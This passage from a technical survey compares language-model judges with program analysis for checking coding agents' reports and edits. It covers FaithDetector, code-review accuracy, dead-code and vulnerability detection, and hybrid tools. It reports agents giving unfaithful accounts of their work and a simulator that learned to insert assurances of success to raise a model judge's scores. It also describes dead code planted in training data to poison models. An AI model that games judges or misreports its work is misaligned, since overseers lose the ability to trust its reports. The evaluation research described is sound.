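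FaithDetector also depends on what the agent looked at. In case C, the line that overwrites the 30 is just below the edit, so the log probably shows it. But if the overriding value is in a file the agent never opened, the log may contain nothing that contradicts the claim. An analyser reads that file anyway. Yang and colleagues excluded claims they couldn't settle from the log, so the 86.98% doesn't cover them. However, the log can reveal a wrong count or a push to the wrong branch, which no analysis of the code would find.

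### Judging whether code is correct

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether agents can review finished code. They first had ten models work through series of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. A request counted as done if the code passed hidden tests based on the original developers' tests. They then took 109 wrong implementations by each model and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model.

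All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without being told who had written them. They could run the code and write their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Here are four of the ten:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
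| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

The Claude models accepted nearly all the code they reviewed. GPT-6 Astra rejected more than half, but it rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so a rejection was little evidence that the code was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it told the wrong and correct versions apart in only 18.8% of the pairs.

Running the code didn't help reviewers much. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewer's tests ran and exercised the code, yet even Claude Opus 5.5 wrote tests that the wrong version failed and the correct version passed for only 12.8% of pairs. A reviewer's tests depend on how it interprets the request. The three GPT models also accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those written by other models. This fits the evidence that models make some of the same errors as each other and are most likely to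 repeat their own.

The 53% figure may somewhat understate the reviewers' ability. The wrong implementations were all ones that agents had submitted as finished, so the agents had probably already fixed the mistakes they could easily notice. Some requests may also leave out requirements, which a reviewer would then have no way to know about. Language models wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and three models checked that each request contained enough information, but no person has checked this yet.

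Program analysis can detect some of the failures, because agents sometimes left their new code unreachable. But for nearly every model, the most common cause of failure was breaking something unrelated to the request, and a search for changes that have no effect wouldn't catch that.

Models can also find faults that don't exist. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in short C++ programs from programming contests. The models saw only the current code, with no tests and no record of earlier rounds. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit per round, without random sampling, it broke 29.3% of correct programs per round in series that began with a correct program. In series that began with a wrong one, it repaired 2.3% of wrong programs per round. When it rewrote the whole file instead, it broke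 16.5% and repaired 10.1%. With random sampling, whole-file rewriting broke 1.5% of correct programs per round and repaired 0.4% of wrong ones.

Some series never settled because the model kept making and undoing the same change. A few of these loops alternated between a correct program and a broken one.

This suggests that a false alarm about a working edit could lead an agent to damage it. Newer agents seem less likely to do so. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions from GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random, the agents' work still passed after about 98% of the resulting repair rounds. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed series by at most 2 percentage points. These agents could run the program, while Wang-Lin and colleagues' models could only reread it.

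### Why the same model can score 92% and 51%

The two results are hard to compare directly because only a fifth of the claims in FaithDetector's test were unfaithful, whereas half of the code in the review experiment was wrong. A checker that accepted everything would have been right about 79% of the claims but only 50% of the code. Averaging the share of bad items caught and the share of good items accepted removes this difference:

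| Use of GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 92.4% |
| Plain prompt about the report | 77.8% |
| Review of finished code | about 51% |

The gap remains even though the model is the same. Much of it probably comes from where the evidence is. Suppose an agent times a request, the log shows that the request timed out after 5 seconds, and the agent reports 30. A reviewer can check this report by finding one line and comparing two numbers. If nobody timed a request, the actual timeout isn't written down anywhere, so a reviewer of case E has to notice the cap, find the value of `LIMIT` and work out the minimum.

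A report can also be faithful when the code is wrong. The report "I changed the timeout and all 12 tests passed" may be true in case F, where requests now wait 0.03 seconds. FaithDetector should accept that report even though a code reviewer should reject the edit.

Giving a language model the agent's log is a reasonable way to check what the agent did, such as which tests it ran and where it pushed the result. There is much weaker evidence that a model can confirm behaviour that nobody has observed.

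### Questions about what a program can do

Dead code gives a more direct comparison with program analysis. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DCE-LLM*, collected Java and Python programs from programming contests. To label unused code, they ran two conventional tools, Vulture and the code editor IntelliJ IDEA, and treated their findings as correct. For unreachable code, they planted blocks behind conditions that are never true. This is one of their patterns, adapted to the running example:

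```python
if math.floor(wait) > wait:
    timeout = 30
```

Rounding a number down never makes it larger, so the timeout never changes. IntelliJ IDEA, the best-performing conventional tool, detected 18 of the 62 patterns.

DCE-LLM works in two stages. First, a small model estimates the probability that a program contains dead code, then repeats the estimate with each line removed or masked in turn. If the probability falls, that line is probably dead. A larger model, trained on examples of dead code, then judges the suspect lines, explains its verdict and writes a corrected program.

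| | Unused code: recall / precision | Planted unreachable code: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tools | 100% / 100% (by definition) | 6.0% / 100% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% / 36.2% | 83.0% / 52.1% |
| DCE-LLM | 93.7% / 94.3% | 95.9% / 97.5% |

The last column favours the models, since Chen and colleagues selected patterns that mostly escape simple rules. They didn't test a solver, which could prove that the condition above is always false if given a description of `floor`. The column for unused code favours the conventional tools, because the answer key includes any mistakes they made. DCE-LLM's score there shows that it can imitate those tools, but doesn't show that it is right as often as they are. The test did include patterns that DCE-LLM hadn't seen, because only 32 of the 62 went into training.

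Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, looked for dead code that attackers plant in training data to influence the models that learn from it. One example is a loop that runs while `random()` exceeds 68, although `random()` never exceeds 1. Their method, DEPA, uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Each line gets a score, which is the average perplexity of versions of the program that keep the line but omit one of the others. DEPA flags a line if

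$$\text{score} > \mu + 1.5\,\sigma,$$

where μ is the average score in the file and σ is the standard deviation.

On one set of short Python programs, the conventional tools Vulture and Pylint flagged none of the planted code as dead. DEPA located it with 90% to 98% accuracy, depending on the kind of attack, but was poor at identifying which programs contained planted code. Only 5% of the programs did, and DEPA's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28.

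DEPA also measures whether a line looks out of place, not whether it can run. The function `fetch_patiently` in case B looks ordinary, so it would probably get a low score, but a search of the call graph immediately finds that nothing calls it.

GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter model behind DEPA are old, and current models would probably do better on both tests, but they still make mistakes about which code can run. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the coding agent Claude Code made about ImageMagick, an image-processing program. A function reserves memory and, under one condition, returns without releasing it. Claude Code judged this path safe because the function releases the memory 46 lines further down, but those lines can't run once the function has returned. This particular error is easy for an analyser to avoid,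 because a control-flow graph has no arrow from the early return to the release.

### Both methods on the same projects

Li and colleagues, whose study is mainly about security, compared conventional analysers with general coding agents and with specialised systems that combine a language model and a fixed procedure. They measured what each tool finds using 265 known vulnerabilities, and its false-discovery rate (the share of its warnings that are wrong) using current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects. Not every tool covered every language or type of vulnerability.

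| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found | Wrong warnings, C and C++ | Wrong warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 (agent) | 165 of 265 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 (agent) | 192 of 265 | 74% | 82% |
| CodeQL (analyser) | 37 of 265 | 86% | 77% |
| SpotBugs (analyser) | 23 of 155 | not tested | 86% |
| RepoAudit with Claude Sonnet 3.5 (specialised) | 0 of 110 | 93% | not tested |

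The agents found far more vulnerabilities than the analysers. Codex had by far the lowest share of wrong warnings, but it issued only 22 for C and C++, two of them wrong, and 22 for Java, seven of them wrong. Li and colleagues also used Codex to label the warnings as right or wrong, including its own. They checked 621 of these labels by hand and found 94% of them correct. The known vulnerabilities came from public collections, so some may have been in the models' training data.

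When a tool checks for inert changes, reporting a path that doesn't exist makes it miss an inert change instead of raising a false alarm. A tool with a 90% false-discovery rate in security could therefore raise few false alarms about edits and still miss many inert ones.

The researchers classified 5,896 wrong warnings by cause. Misjudging the role of a point in the program, such as where untrusted data enters, caused 3,734 of them, and losing context between functions caused another 861. Most of the errors were therefore more like choosing a bad slicing criterion than failing to follow a path.

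None of these experiments compares the two methods on the same agents' claims. Yang and colleagues didn't test a program analyser, Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers judged code instead of reports, and Li and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities. A higher score for one method in any of these experiments therefore doesn't show that it would be better at finding inert changes.

### Cost, repeatability and misleading text

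The gap in time and expense is widest when a tool has to read a whole project. The specialised systems in Li and colleagues' study used between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of tokens (pieces of text) per project. The most expensive run cost $1,247.66, and the longest took 4,638 minutes, or more than three days. ValueCheck, the data-flow tool described earlier, analysed all of Linux in 28 minutes, but it performs a simpler check, and the expensive runs used older models. Reviewing one edit also takes much less time and money than scanning a project. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, each review could use up to 60 model calls and 45 minutes of running tools.

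An analyser normally gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same code with the same version and settings, while a model's answer often varies. Meta's repair agent, for example, fixed 43.9% of a set of failures in a single attempt but 61.0% in at least one of five attempts. Running a model several times can reveal this uncertainty, but it takes several times as much compute. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, since an analyser that doesn't account for a plugin raises the same false alarm on every run until somebody adds a rule.

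Explanations from models are easier to read than those from program analysis. FaithDetector quotes the part of the log that contradicts a claim, while Chen and colleagues found that code editors explain unused code only with fixed templates. But a fluent explanation can be wrong. When Claude Code explained why it accepted the leak in ImageMagick, it cited a real line that releases the memory, so a developer could at least check the explanation.

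Models also handle new languages better. DCE-LLM was trained only on Java and Python, but it found 85% of the unused code in 275 Go files, with 97% precision. A conventional tool needs at least a parser for each language. Models can also read both sides of a boundary where a call graph often stops, such as the one between a web page and the Python server behind it. However, the vulnerabilities that the agents missed in Li and colleagues' study tended to be in longer files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, neither agent found the project's own function for reserving memory. File length had little effect on the systems that worked from control-flow graphs.

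Text that has no effect on the program can affect a model's verdict. Unlike an analyser, a reviewing model reads the comments and may also read the agent's confident report. Yang and colleagues cite work by Advani (2026) in which model judges relied on confident closing language. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a simulator of an agent's environment, which learned to raise its scores from a model judge by inserting assurances of success into its output, without becoming more accurate. The effect depends on the judge. In another experiment they cite, persuasive answers with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons.

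Irrelevant code can mislead models too. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Khare and colleagues in which inserting dead code lowered models' accuracy at finding vulnerabilities by up to 12.7%. None of these experiments placed a false comment next to a change that had no effect, so they don't show how often such a comment would keep a model from noticing the problem. A simple precaution is to remove the comments and withhold the agent's report when a model judges the code, though this also removes accurate comments that would have helped.

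### A model proposes the query and an analyser answers it

Analysers often fail because they lack knowledge about a project, and models can sometimes supply it. Li and colleagues demonstrated the size of this problem with 50 memory leaks in C and C++ programs. They repeated the test after telling each tool which of the project's functions reserve and release memory:

| Tool | Leaks found before | Leaks found after |
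|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |

CodeQL followed values through the program the same way in both tests. It had missed half of the leaks only because nobody had specified what it should look for.

A system called IRIS uses a language model to provide this kind of information. The model marks the functions in a Java project where untrusted data could enter and those where it could do harm. CodeQL then searches for paths from one to the other, and the model reviews the paths it finds. Of 105 known vulnerabilities, IRIS with GPT-5.4 found 33, while CodeQL with its standard rules found 17. About 7% of IRIS's warnings matched a known vulnerability, compared with about 8% of CodeQL's.

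INFERROI combines a language model with program analysis to find files and connections that a program opens but fails to close. The model labels the statements that open, close or test such a resource. INFERROI then runs an ordinary search of the control-flow graph for a path from an opening statement to the end of the function that doesn't close the resource. With GPT-5.4 it found 33 of 50 known cases, while CodeQL found 5.

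Other combinations did badly. KNighter has a model write a new rule for the Clang analyser from an earlier bug fix. It found none of the 110 known vulnerabilities in C and C++, partly because its rules copied details of the fixes they came from. LLMDFA found only one of 39 in Java. In the other 38, the functions its model picked as start and end points didn't match those involved in the vulnerability.

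The same division of work suits an agent's claim. To check that "requests now wait 30 seconds", a model could read the project and propose four things:

1. The program starts at `main`.
2. The promised output is the `timeout` argument of every `netlib.get` call that `main` can reach.
3. The library counts in seconds.
4. `LIMIT` is always 5.

The slicer needs only the entry point and the output, and it would then raise an alarm in case D. A solver would also use the unit and the limit. A person can review four short statements faster than a whole edit, and an analyser can test some of them, for example by searching for other places that set `LIMIT`.

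The analyser can't correct a wrong query, so a query proposed by a model needs to be tested like any other, by running it on working edits and on deliberately broken ones.

### A model sorts an analyser's alarms

The opposite arrangement has the analyser raise alarms and a model decide which ones a developer should see. Take the earlier example of 1,000 changes, of which 10 are inert. The analyser raises 9 correct alarms and 49.5 false ones. What a model adds depends on how well it can answer the question that each alarm raises:

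| Who sorts the alarms | Correct alarms kept | False alarms kept | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| A model as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5 at reviewing code | 2.1 | 3.9 | 35% |
| A model as accurate as FaithDetector at checking claims | 7.8 | 1.1 | 88% |

Neither set of error rates comes from sorting alarms about inert changes, and the calculation assumes that a model judges the analyser's mistakes at least as accurately as other cases. The calculation still shows the danger of trusting a weak reviewer. The developer would see 6 alarms instead of 58, and a larger share of them would be right, but the reviewer would wrongly dismiss the alarms for 7 of the 9 inert changes that the analyser had found.

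The analyser can make the model's task easier by including its evidence. Reviewers did badly on broad questions like "Is this edit correct?" If the analyser reports that no call leads to `fetch_patiently`, the model only has to check whether anything registers that function by name. It can point to the line if one exists, and a test run can then confirm it. Requiring the model to cite such a line before dismissing an alarm also makes it less likely to discard real faults. GPT-5.5 discarded real faults when it judged Linux warnings without EVIDENT.

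Alternatively, the model can review code that the analyser accepted, as GPT-5 does in Makora's training. This is meant to catch problems the analyser missed instead of reducing its false alarms, but the model adds a new false alarm each time it wrongly rejects code.

### Feedback while the agent is working

A check can also help an agent before it writes its report. Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, describe an agent at Meta that starts from a failing test, searches the code and writes a fix. After each edit, it can receive errors from static analysis tools, the results of the failing tests, or both. The researchers measured each kind of feedback on 123 real failures in 15 programming languages:

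| Feedback | Failures fixed in one attempt | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 (28.5%) | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 42 (34.1%) | 8.4 |
| Tests | 54 (43.9%) | 12.2 |
| Both | 52 (42.3%) | 11.8 |

Static analysis helped when the agent had no test results, but less than the tests did. Adding it to the tests made a difference of only two failures (54 and 52), though it lowered the rate of errors during the agent's work from 1.0% to 0.2%. Meta used both static analysis and tests in production.

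The comparison favours the tests, because the agent was running the same tests that decided whether it had succeeded. It also provides little evidence about analyses that expose changes that have no effect, because the static tools were meant to catch problems such as code that doesn't build or breaks a style rule. Maddila and colleagues don't mention slicing or comparing versions. The agent used Llama models that are now old.

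Meta had a second model judge each fix before an engineer saw it, because a fix can pass a test in an unsuitable way. On 244 fixes that engineers had labelled, 86.7% of the model's rejections were right. That is only about 10 percentage points better than rejecting every fix, which would have been right 76.6% of the time because engineers had found 187 of the 244 unacceptable.

During a three-month trial, engineers reviewed 80% of the fixes that had passed all these checks. They accepted 31.5% of those, or about a quarter of all the fixes that had passed. Some of the others were partly correct, and engineers used them as a starting point for their own fixes.
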